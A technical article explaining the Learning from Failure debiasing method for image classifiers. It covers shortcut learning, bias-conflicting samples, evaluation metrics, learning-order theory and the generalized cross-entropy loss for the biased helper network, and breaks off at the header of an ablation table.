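# Learning from failure: debiasing a classifier with an intentionally biased second network

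## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of a second, biased network

Learning from Failure (LfF) is a method for training a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, on data in which some incidental property nearly always matches the class label. Such a property is a shortcut because a network can use it to get almost every training example right without learning the property that matters. The standard small example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in, say, 99% of the images and one of the other nine colours in the remaining 1%. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained an ordinary network on these images to name the digit, then tested it on digits whose colour was unrelated to their identity. It got 50.34% right, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on images without the link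 between digit and colour. LfF aims to recover the lost accuracy by using a second network deliberately trained to rely on colour.

### Attributes, samples and losses

The digit here is the target attribute, the property the classifier is meant to predict. The colour is the bias attribute, which matches the label in most of the training data but does not define the class. Nam and colleagues put two conditions on a biased dataset. The bias attribute a_b must leave almost no uncertainty about the label y (H(y | a_b) ≈ 0, where H is the conditional entropy), and there must be a decision rule that classifies by a_b instead of by the target. A sample is bias-aligned if that rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. If most 3s are red, a red 3 is aligned and a green 3 is conflicting. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature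 Augmentation*, give the more natural example of bird photographs, most of which show a blue sky. The few photographs of birds on the ground are the conflicting samples. The conflicting share is the percentage of training samples that are bias-conflicting, which is 1% in the digit example above, though some papers report the aligned percentage, 99%, instead.

Nothing in the images themselves makes the colour a bias. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people make it one when they choose the task. If the task were to predict the colour, the digit would be the bias attribute.

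The loss that a network minimises helps explain why it settles for the shortcut. A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are positive and sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5 and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training, minimises the average of this loss over all training samples, weighted equally.

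The problem starts with averaging the loss over all samples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a loss of log 10, about 2.30. If it instead uses only colour, putting 0.99 on the digit that usually has that colour and dividing the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine, its average loss falls to −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log(0.01/9), or roughly 0.08, a reduction of about 97%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the conflicting samples, which number about 600 in a training set of 60,000, so learning the shapes of the digits can lower the average only a little further.

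### Three ways of measuring the damage

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut can still score well. Work on debiasing therefore uses other measures. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the target and bias attributes are uncorrelated, typically because every combination of the two has the same number of samples. Conflicting accuracy is accuracy on only the bias-conflicting test samples.

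On Colored MNIST, it is easy to convert between unbiased accuracy and conflicting accuracy. There are ten digits and ten colours, so a tenth of the unbiased test set is aligned, and unbiased accuracy is 0.1 times the accuracy on aligned samples plus 0.9 times the accuracy on conflicting samples. Nam and colleagues report a conflicting accuracy of 44.83% for ordinary training at a 1% conflicting share. If the network classifies practically all aligned samples correctly, the formula gives an unbiased accuracy of 50.35%, which agrees with their measured figure. A network that used only the colour would score 10% on the unbiased set and zero on the conflicting samples.

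Unbiased accuracy overstates a biased classifier's performance much more when there are only two classes, because half of the test set is aligned and a classifier that relies only on the shortcut already scores 50%. For this reason, Lee and colleagues reported only conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the target attribute and gender as the bias attribute.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is one combination of target and bias attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to show how far accuracy on one group can fall below the average. The table gives their results for ordinary training on two image datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.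 Average accuracy is measured on test data with the same or nearly the same mix of groups as the training data.

| Dataset | Target attribute | Bias attribute | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
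| MultiNLI | relation between the sentences | presence of negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training data, even in their worst group. They had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land but still failed on new ones. So after ordinary training, a network's errors on the training set no longer show which samples conflict with the shortcut. Using errors to find those samples requires keeping the network from fitting them.

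### What bias labels cost

Bias labels record each sample's bias attribute, such as the colour of a digit or the background behind a bird. They make debiasing fairly direct. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, uses the labels to divide the training data into groups and minimises the highest group loss. Combined with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

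These labels are hard to get because somebody must first discover that the shortcut exists, and then somebody who understands it must go through the samples. A case from radiology shows both steps. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for the condition, so it appears in the images of patients whom doctors have already treated. A board-certified radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for chance, was 0.94 for cases with a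 drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network was therefore worse at detecting the untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones. The labels covered only the test set, and training with them would require labelling the training images too.

For some shortcuts, it is unclear what the labels would be. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* that labeling images by texture would first require a list of all possible textures.

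Automating the group labels has so far helped less than hoped. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small, heavily biased datasets. They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind a network's decisions. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the conflicting groups very small. They conclude that needing group labels hinders many of the methods in practice, since manual annotation is often infeasible.

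Another approach is to have a language model guess the bias attribute from the class names. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset of vehicle images with two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. A plain linear classifier on the fixed image features of a large pretrained model had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. PRISM, a method that removes the attributes a language model proposes, lowered this to 3.23%. Giving PRISM correct descriptions of both shortcuts raised it only to 17.74%, so wrong guesses explain part of the failure and the removal step must account for the rest. The language model guessed wrong because the second shortcut had been pasted in when the dataset was built and could not be inferred from general knowledge of the world.

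### A second network in place of the labels

LfF avoids the need for bias labels by training two networks on the same data. The first, the biased network f_B, is trained to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, so that it classifies aligned samples correctly and conflicting samples wrongly. Its loss on a sample therefore indicates whether the sample is aligned or conflicting. The second, the debiased network f_D, is trained with more weight on the samples that f_B gets wrong and less on those it gets right. If the aligned images in the example above each get a hundredth of the weight of a conflicting image, the 600 conflicting images count for about as much as the 59,400 aligned ones, and f_D can no longer reach a low loss by relying on colour alone. Only f_D is kept after training.

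The method works only if some training samples conflict with the bias. If none do, the biased network f_B makes no informative mistakes, and no weighting of the samples can separate digit from colour.

Before LfF, several groups in 2019 built biased helper models for language tasks, each from knowledge of a particular bias. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) addresses visual question answering, where a program answers a question about a picture. Most bananas in the data are yellow, so a model can answer "what color is the banana" without using the picture. RUBi adds a branch that receives only the question and multiplies the main model's scores by a mask with values between 0 and 1. In the paper's worked example, the mask favours "yellow". This lowers the loss for a picture of a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, leaving little to learn, and raises the loss for a green banana from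 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi removes the branch after training.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a bias-only model on features they knew to be misleading, such as the type of question. They then trained the main model in combination with it, making the probability of each class proportional to p·b, where p is the main model's probability and b is the bias-only model's. When b is already high for the correct answer, the main model gains little by also predicting it. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, concurrently proposed the same product under the name DRiFt. Their biased classifiers saw only one sentence of each pair, or crude features such as word overlap. They also showed that a sample contributes no gradient when the biased classifier is certain and correct, and contributes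 the same gradient as in ordinary training when the biased classifier assigns equal probability to every class.

In a synthetic test, Clark and colleagues found a flaw in the plain product. When the main model could detect that the bias-only model was unreliable, it learned to overcorrect for the bias. It gave the class favored by the bias an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Their remedy, LearnedMixin, lets the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model for each sample, which raised the average to 34.5%.

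As a baseline, they also tried a method much closer to LfF, weighting each sample by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct class. It did poorly when the shortcut only ruled out one of three answers, because the bias-only model then gave the correct class a probability of about one half on nearly every sample, making the weights almost equal. This kind of weighting requires a biased model that is clearly right on some samples and clearly wrong on others.

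Bahng and colleagues carried the idea over to images with ReBias. Their biased network has a small receptive field, meaning that each of its internal units sees only a small patch of the image, so it can pick up colour and texture but hardly any shape. They trained the main network to classify correctly while keeping its outputs statistically independent of the biased network's. On their own coloured version of MNIST the biased network looked at single pixels. It scored 100% on test images with the usual colours and 10% on the unbiased set, exactly what pure reliance on colour should give. ReBias raised unbiased accuracy from 33.4% to 64.2% at a conflicting share of 0.3%, but at 1% it brought no gain, 88.1% against 89.1% for ordinary training. (That 89.1% is far above the 50.34% of Nam and colleagues at the same nominal share. Bahng and colleagues coloured the background instead of the digit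 and used a different kind of network, so figures from the two papers do not compare directly.)

None of these methods requires users to label individual samples, but someone must still know the shortcut well enough to build a model that can use nothing else. A question-only model, for example, cannot learn a shortcut based on a chest drain. Nam and colleagues replaced this knowledge with a single assumption, that a network learns the shortcut before it learns the target attribute. If that holds, a network of ordinary design can serve as f_B, provided that its training reinforces whatever it learns first. By their account, the user only has to judge, yes or no, whether the bias in the data behaves this way. This is much less to ask, but it is still a judgement about data in which nobody has labelled the shortcut, and if it is wrong, f_B singles out the wrong samples.

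The procedure, with its later additions, runs as follows:

1. Check that the shortcut is easier to learn than the target attribute and that the training data contain some conflicting samples.
2. Set up f_B and f_D and draw a small batch of training samples.
3. Update f_B with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that favours the samples it already classifies well. Some later methods train several biased networks instead of one.
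4. Compute the relative difficulty score of each sample, which is f_B's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses.
5. Update f_D with the cross-entropy of each sample multiplied by its score. In the method of Lee and colleagues, f_D also trains on synthetic conflicting examples, made by swapping internal features between images.
6. Repeat from the drawing of a batch until a stopping point, which one has to choose without bias labels.
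7. Discard f_B and measure f_D's unbiased, conflicting or worst-group accuracy on a test set that has bias labels or was built to break the shortcut.

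## Checking that the shortcut is learned before the intended feature

LfF assumes that a network learns the bias attribute before the target attribute. This can hold for a pair of attributes but fail when their roles are swapped.

### Exchanging the target and the bias

Every image in Colored MNIST has both a digit and a colour, so a network can be trained to name either one. Nam and colleagues trained one ordinary network on each task, both at a conflicting share of 1%. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object in which each kind nearly always has the same type of corruption. The first version uses effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the second uses mostly noise and blur. The table compares the unbiased accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained on data in which the two attributes are not linked.

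| Dataset | Target | Bias | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% | 47.79% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.0% | 0.03% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% | 71.60% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% | 1.28% |
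| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | object | corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% | 73.56% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | corruption | object | 98.64% | 99.80% | 1.16% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a model trained on the biased dataset does worse on the unbiased test set than a model trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. Read strictly, this definition would also make the biases that cause small drops on the corruption task malignant, since those drops are several times larger than the reported spread between runs. In practice, "benign" means the drop is too small to matter.

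The definition refers only to test accuracy. To explain the asymmetry, Nam and colleagues propose that colour is "easier" to learn than shape. A classifier can lower its loss using either attribute, and they argue that it relies on whichever is easier to use.

The same asymmetry appears in medical images. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combined 5,000 pneumonia cases from one public collection with 5,000 healthy cases from another, then added 500 of each with the sources swapped. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source instead. On test images, its area under the ROC curve was 0.965 for aligned samples and 0.312 for conflicting ones, which is worse than chance. A network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of relying on whether the patient had pneumonia.

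Luo and colleagues also built a dataset in which the bias attribute was gender and the target was pneumothorax. Its conflicting share was similar to the first dataset's (about 11% against 9%), but the gap between aligned and conflicting cases was much smaller (0.894 against 0.772). LfF raised the average of the aligned and conflicting figures from 0.639 to 0.780 on the first dataset, but did not improve it on the second (0.833 before, 0.831 after). Correlations of similar strength can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and the conflicting share alone is a poor guide to whether LfF will help.

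### What the loss curves look like

Nam and colleagues also plotted the training loss of aligned and conflicting samples separately. Under a malignant bias, the loss of the aligned samples drops quickly to almost zero. The loss of the conflicting samples rises at first and begins to fall only when the aligned loss is near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

The rise in cross-entropy loss on conflicting samples is expected when a network learns a colour rule. If the network goes from equal probabilities to putting 0.99 on the digit that usually has the colour, its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.01 on an aligned sample but rises to about 6.80 on a conflicting one, because it has become confident in the wrong answer.

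The gradient explains why the fall comes so late. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p_y), so 1 − p_y measures how strongly a sample pushes that score up. At the start, this value is 0.9 for every sample, and the aligned samples outweigh the conflicting ones by 99 to 1. Once the network has learned the colour rule, the aligned samples contribute 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the average and the conflicting samples contribute 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.0100. These contributions balance, so colour alone can't reduce the loss further. Any further reduction must come from features that tell the conflicting samples apart, such as the digit's shape or details unique to a single image.

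Nam and colleagues connect these curves to earlier work on wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets with random ones. Accuracy on validation data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as it memorised the random labels. They also trained a network for one pass over the data from 100 different starting points. Many real images were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified across these runs, whereas images of random pixels varied in difficulty only about as much as expected by chance. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions.

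According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), correctly labelled samples dominate the gradient early in training, so the network at first predicts the true class even for many mislabelled samples. The mechanism is much the same in Colored MNIST, where the aligned samples dominate and the network at first assigns a green 3 to whichever digit is usually green.

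Many methods for learning with noisy labels rely on what *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis, which holds that samples with a consistently small loss are very probably labelled correctly and can be trusted. LfF instead treats a small loss as a sign of the shortcut and gives more weight to samples with a large loss. If a dataset contains both mislabelled samples and samples that conflict with the shortcut, both kinds have a high loss early in training, and the loss curve cannot separate them.

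### Making the shortcut harder to read

If shortcuts harm a classifier because they are easy to learn, a shortcut that is harder to recognise should harm it less. Nam and colleagues tested this at four levels of "difficulty". In Colored MNIST, they drew the colour of each image from a normal distribution around one of ten fixed colours, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 or 0.005. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, they varied the severity of the corruption. The table shows the unbiased accuracy of classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

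| Level | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.97% | 35.37% | 32.00% |
| 2 | 50.92% | 29.30% | 27.62% |
| 3 | 49.66% | 26.44% | 22.14% |
| 4 | 50.34% | 22.72% | 20.71% |

They contradict themselves in describing the result. They first write that a classifier is more likely to suffer from bias when the difficulty of the bias is lower. They then report that classifiers "get more biased as the difficulty of the bias attribute increase", and take this as confirmation. The order of the settings probably explains the contradiction. The standard deviations run from large to small, and a colour with less random variation is easier to recognise, just as severe corruption is easier to recognise than slight corruption. If the levels follow that order, a higher "difficulty" means an easier bias, and the direction of the CIFAR-10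 figures agrees with the first claim.

Even so, the support is weak. On Colored MNIST, where only the colour varies, accuracy hardly changes, perhaps because the ten colours stayed easy to tell apart even at the widest spread. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy falls steadily, but severe corruption also hides the object, so some of the fall would occur without any bias. Separating the two effects would require a network trained on unbiased data at every severity, but Nam and colleagues report one only for their main setting, which matches level 4.

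The paper's figures for conflicting samples are also inconclusive. At level 1 of the first CIFAR-10 version, it reports 44.23% accuracy on these samples for ordinary training. They make up nine tenths of the unbiased test set, so unbiased accuracy must be at least 39.8%, but the reported value is 35.37%. Swapping the target and bias provides much better evidence that the choice of attributes matters.

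### Whether LfF does without human knowledge

In the version submitted to NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference, Nam and colleagues criticised earlier methods for relying on domain knowledge. Reviewers disputed how little their own method, LfF, assumes. One objected that LfF also relies on domain knowledge, because a user must know that colour is unwanted in the task at hand and that a network learns colour faster than digits. The same reviewer noted that the experiments used human definitions of the bias for evaluation, which could steer design choices towards those biases.

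Nam and colleagues answer in the published paper that the method does use human knowledge, but only an easy yes-or-no judgement about the bias. The reviewer accepted this on condition that the paper explained it fairly. The chair who summed up the reviews still called LfF the first successful "unsupervised" method for correcting such biases, which is true only in the sense that it needs no bias labels.

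The reply is reasonable about the effort required, but the single yes combines two judgements, that a network learns colour first and that colour is unwanted. An experiment can decide the first. The second depends on the task people choose, as Mucsányi and colleagues pointed out, so no experiment on the images can decide it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the general point that a method with no knowledge of the bias has to assume something about it. It gives early learning as a representative assumption and includes LfF among the methods that exploit a biased model.

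Another reviewer objected to dividing attributes into malignant and benign, because the same attribute might be either one depending on the number of samples, the length of training, the learning rate, the weight decay or the architecture. The definition can accommodate this because it compares two models trained in the same way. But an attribute found to be malignant with one network and training recipe may not be malignant with another.

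The first reviewer also asked for a general statement of what makes a cue quick to learn. After the reply, the reviewer still found descriptions such as "local patterns" and "high-level concepts" hand-wavy.

### What later work has found about learning order

Researchers have no agreed measure of how easy a feature is to learn. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several in use, including the complexity of the simplest network that can learn the feature, the number of linear pieces needed to separate the classes, and the feature's size and position in the image. These measures may disagree about which of two features is easier.

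One candidate is variance, which can be computed from raw data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, with digits 0–4 mostly red and 5–9 mostly green, the difference between the two colours accounts for 25.43% of all variance in the pixels, and the two leading principal components (the directions in which the images vary most) largely preserve colour. This account fits colours and backgrounds, which fill much of an image, better than it fits a chest drain, a thin tube that covers few pixels.

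Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition that also includes the conflicting share. For two classes, they proved that the shortcut dominates early training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the target feature and α is the aligned share. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of samples in which the shortcut agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. At a conflicting share of 1% it is 0.98, so a shortcut only slightly stronger than the target feature is enough. At 30% it is 0.4, and the shortcut has to be more than two and a half times as strong.

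When the condition holds, the expected loss is initially below log 2, the loss of an even guess, for every aligned sample and above it for every conflicting one. The proof applies to a simplified regime in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Fazla and Hashemi leave the two strengths as unknown quantities, so nobody can evaluate the inequality before training. They did observe the same order in a standard image network on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

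*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, without the linear simplification, that the shortcut is learned first. Each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in the conflicting samples, and the rest are noise. In a network with one hidden layer, training increases the weights on the target feature and the shortcut by a similar factor at each step, but the shortcut gets a head start of roughly √d. Once the network relies on the shortcut, its large margins on the aligned samples suppress the growth of the target weights exponentially. If the network is trained for long enough that it would have learned the target without the shortcut present, its accuracy approaches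 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows.

The theorem requires the conflicting share to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. In the calculation, the target weights grow at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.09 at a conflicting share of 1% and 0.40 at 10%. The target feature can therefore overtake the shortcut, but this takes more than four times as long at 1% as at 10%. In the simulations, some neurons ended up with the target and others kept the shortcut, so the network never fully lost it. The first phase also sets a minimum training time for methods that are guided by the errors of a briefly trained network. If training stops before the network has learned the shortcut, its errors may have little to do with the conflicting samples.

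A network can learn the shortcut and the target at the same time when the target has easy parts. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested "staircase" functions, which take the sign of a sum of increasingly long terms, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. A network learns the short terms first. When the target was a 14-term staircase and the shortcut a 7-term one, the network learned both concurrently. Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods that assume a clean separation between the two can fail completely, and they include LfF among these methods. They chose staircases because the resulting loss curves resemble those on real datasets, which makes the counterexample harder to dismiss as artificial.

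They also found that a shortcut almost as complex as the target still slows the learning of the target considerably. A bias can therefore lower accuracy, which makes it malignant by Nam and colleagues' definition, without being learned clearly before the target. Nam and colleagues treat these two properties together, but LfF needs the bias to be learned clearly first. A drop in unbiased accuracy is a reason to look at the loss curves but cannot replace them.

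*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) measures a feature's difficulty by prediction depth, roughly the layer at which a network's final answer is already settled. If the average depths of the shortcut and the intended feature are too close, one cannot predict which the model will rely on. The paper conjectures that a smaller gap makes the outcome vary more between random initialisations.

### Checking a new dataset

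Fully swapping the target and the bias is rarely practical outside constructed datasets, because it needs a bias label on every training image. The malignant/benign definition also needs an unbiased training set for comparison. Plotting loss curves requires much less. Someone who already suspects a shortcut can collect perhaps a hundred aligned and a hundred conflicting images, train an ordinary network, and plot the average loss of each group. Collecting these images deliberately is better than labelling a random sample, because if 1% of the images are conflicting, a random 500 would contain only about five of them.

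It helps to keep some of these images out of training. If the network has learned the shortcut, the conflicting loss should rise on the held-out images too. If the loss later falls only on the training images, that suggests the network has memorised them, whereas a fall on both sets suggests it has begun to learn the target.

The measurements have to start early. With the batch size of 256 that Nam and colleagues used, one pass through Colored MNIST takes only 235 updates, so a curve with one point per pass could fail to show the rise. Recording the loss every ten or twenty updates during the first pass takes little extra compute.

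Without bias labels, one can still plot the distribution of losses over all samples at the same intervals. For two classes, Fazla and Hashemi's result suggests drawing a line at log 2. For K balanced classes, log K is the natural counterpart, though their theorem does not cover that case. If the network learns the shortcut first, the losses of a large group of samples should quickly drop below the line, while those of a small group rise above it before falling. Repeating the run from several starting points, as Arpit and colleagues did, shows which samples are in the small group every time. If the membership changes a lot, the network may not be learning the shortcut clearly earlier than the intended feature.

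A small, stable group of samples with high losses shows that the network learns some samples late, but not why. Those samples may be mislabelled, rare or simply hard. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that some groups are harder than others even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut. Somebody therefore has to compare the late samples with early ones of the same class to find what the early ones share. If nearly all the birds learned early have sky behind them and the ones learned late do not, the background is a plausible shortcut, and a few dozen new photographs of birds on the ground can test it.

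Grouping samples automatically by the network's own features is less reliable because the groups can mix the shortcut with noise or genuine variation in the target, as *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns. The paper's method takes candidate groupings from several representations of the same images, then tests each grouping in the features of the model that needs correcting.

If no late group appears, the bias may be benign, the training data may contain no conflicting samples, or the network may be learning both features at once. The plot looks similar in all three cases. Testing the network on a few images that break the suspected shortcut can at least show whether the network relies on it.

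## Training the biased network with generalized cross-entropy

An ordinary network learns the shortcut first but then goes on to learn other features. On Colored MNIST, it ends up classifying about 45% of the conflicting test images correctly, so it has also learned something about digits. If it were used as the biased network f_B, it would have a low loss on many of the samples it is supposed to single out. LfF therefore trains f_B with generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that makes the network keep relying on whatever it learned first.

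### The loss and its origin

For a sample whose correct class has probability p, the loss is

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

The generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, equals 1 − p when q = 1. As q approaches 0, the numerator and denominator both approach 0, so L'Hôpital's rule applies. The derivative of the numerator with respect to q is −p^q log p and that of the denominator is 1, so the loss tends to −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. For any q above 0, the loss never exceeds 1/q, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches 0.

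Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) for data in which some labels are wrong. Earlier work had shown that mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − p) for a softmax classifier that gives the labeled class probability p, tolerates randomly wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu found that networks train very slowly with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its best test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. Generalized cross-entropy with q between 0 and 1 falls between these two losses, keeping some of the tolerance while training at a reasonable speed. Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 for most of their experiments, and Nam and colleagues used the same value.

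GCE is meant to prevent overfitting to wrong labels, in which a network memorises exceptions one at a time. The biased network f_B must avoid that too, because in both uses the network should learn the common pattern and not the exceptions. One reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper found the choice of loss poorly motivated, since f_B seems to need more overfitting, to the bias, but here the bias is the common pattern.

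### What the loss does to the gradient

Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters θ gives

∂GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) ∂p/∂θ = p^q · (−(1/p) ∂p/∂θ) = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ,

where CE is the cross-entropy −log p. Each sample's gradient is therefore its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q.

The factor p^q never exceeds 1, so GCE weakens every sample's gradient, and it weakens those of samples with a low p the most. Nam and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to "easier" samples, but the extra weight is only relative. Samples that the network already fits still have small gradients, because their cross-entropy gradients are small to begin with. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the correct class with a strength of 1 − p, and GCE does so with a strength of p^q(1 − p). The table shows both strengths at q = 0.7.

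| p | Push under cross-entropy, 1 − p | Factor p^0.7 | Push under GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.093 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The derivative of p^q(1 − p) is zero when q(1 − p) = p, so the maximum is at p = q/(1 + q), which is about 0.41 at q = 0.7. The largest updates thus go to samples that the network has partly learned, and a sample at p = 0.9 gets only about half as large an update as one at p = 0.1. GCE differs most from cross-entropy on samples with a very low p. A sample at p = 0.01 gets about ten times as large an update as one at p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, but less than half as large under GCE.

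### How the biased network settles on the shortcut

With ten classes, an untrained network gives every class a probability of roughly 0.1, so the GCE factor is about 0.20 for all samples. A common factor makes little difference to Adam, the optimiser that Nam and colleagues used, because Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. The network therefore starts to learn colour just as it would under cross-entropy.

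The two losses begin to act differently once the network starts using colour to predict the label. On aligned samples, p rises from 0.1, and the push under GCE grows from 0.18 to a peak of 0.32 before declining. On conflicting samples, as p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the push would grow from 0.90 to 0.99 under cross-entropy but drops from 0.18 to 0.04 under GCE. The samples that contradict the colour rule therefore lose influence as the network learns the rule.

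Under cross-entropy, a network that uses only colour settles at a probability of 0.99 for the usual digit, where the gradients from aligned and conflicting samples balance. Under GCE at the same probability, the aligned samples contribute 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.0098, and the conflicting samples contribute 0.01 × 0.0085, or about 0.000085. The aligned contribution is about 115 times larger, so the network keeps becoming more certain of the usual digit.

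For a network that uses only colour, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the digit usually paired with a colour is predicted to be 891 times as probable as each of the others (0.99 divided by 0.01/9). The average GCE is lowest when this ratio is 891^(1/(1−q)), which is about seven billion at q = 0.7. No ordinary training run reaches that ratio, but moving towards it helps LfF because the cross-entropy of f_B on conflicting samples keeps growing, which sets them further apart from the rest.

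The separation takes longer to develop with two classes, as in Waterbirds, CelebA and BFFHQ, because every sample starts near p = 0.5, above the peak. As p for a conflicting sample falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its push hardly changes (0.31 to 0.30), and at p = 0.1 it is still 0.18. GCE begins to reduce the push from these samples only after the shortcut has made the network fairly confident. This is still better than cross-entropy, where the push would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

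GCE never reduces the gradient from a conflicting sample to zero, so f_B can still memorise such samples if it trains for long enough. Zhang and Sabuncu saw this happen with wrong labels. A larger q delayed overfitting, and with q = 0.7 a 34-layer network showed no overfitting at noise rates of up to 50%. With the same q, a shallow convolutional network trained without data augmentation overfitted at 40% noise, ending at 64.79% test accuracy, compared with 74.31% for mean absolute error. Setting q to 0.7 therefore may not prevent memorisation in another network, and later work on LfF has found that its f_B is imperfectly biased.

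Luo and colleagues, who used GCE on chest X-rays, also expected some memorising. On their pneumonia data, the loss fell quickly for aligned samples and stayed much higher for conflicting ones. As a further safeguard, their method can retrain f_B from scratch on its own predictions, thresholded into two classes. A conflicting sample that the first network got wrong then has the label the shortcut implies, so it no longer contradicts the shortcut. They used this second round only on the gender-biased data, where their complete method scored 0.836 and LfF 0.831, a difference smaller than the reported spread between runs. The two methods also train the debiased network differently, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the second round helps.

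### What happens without it

Nam and colleagues tested how much GCE contributes by training f_B with plain cross-entropy and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. The table gives unbiased accuracy when 1% of the training samples are bias-conflicting.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF, f_B trained with cross-entropy | LfF, f_B trained with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
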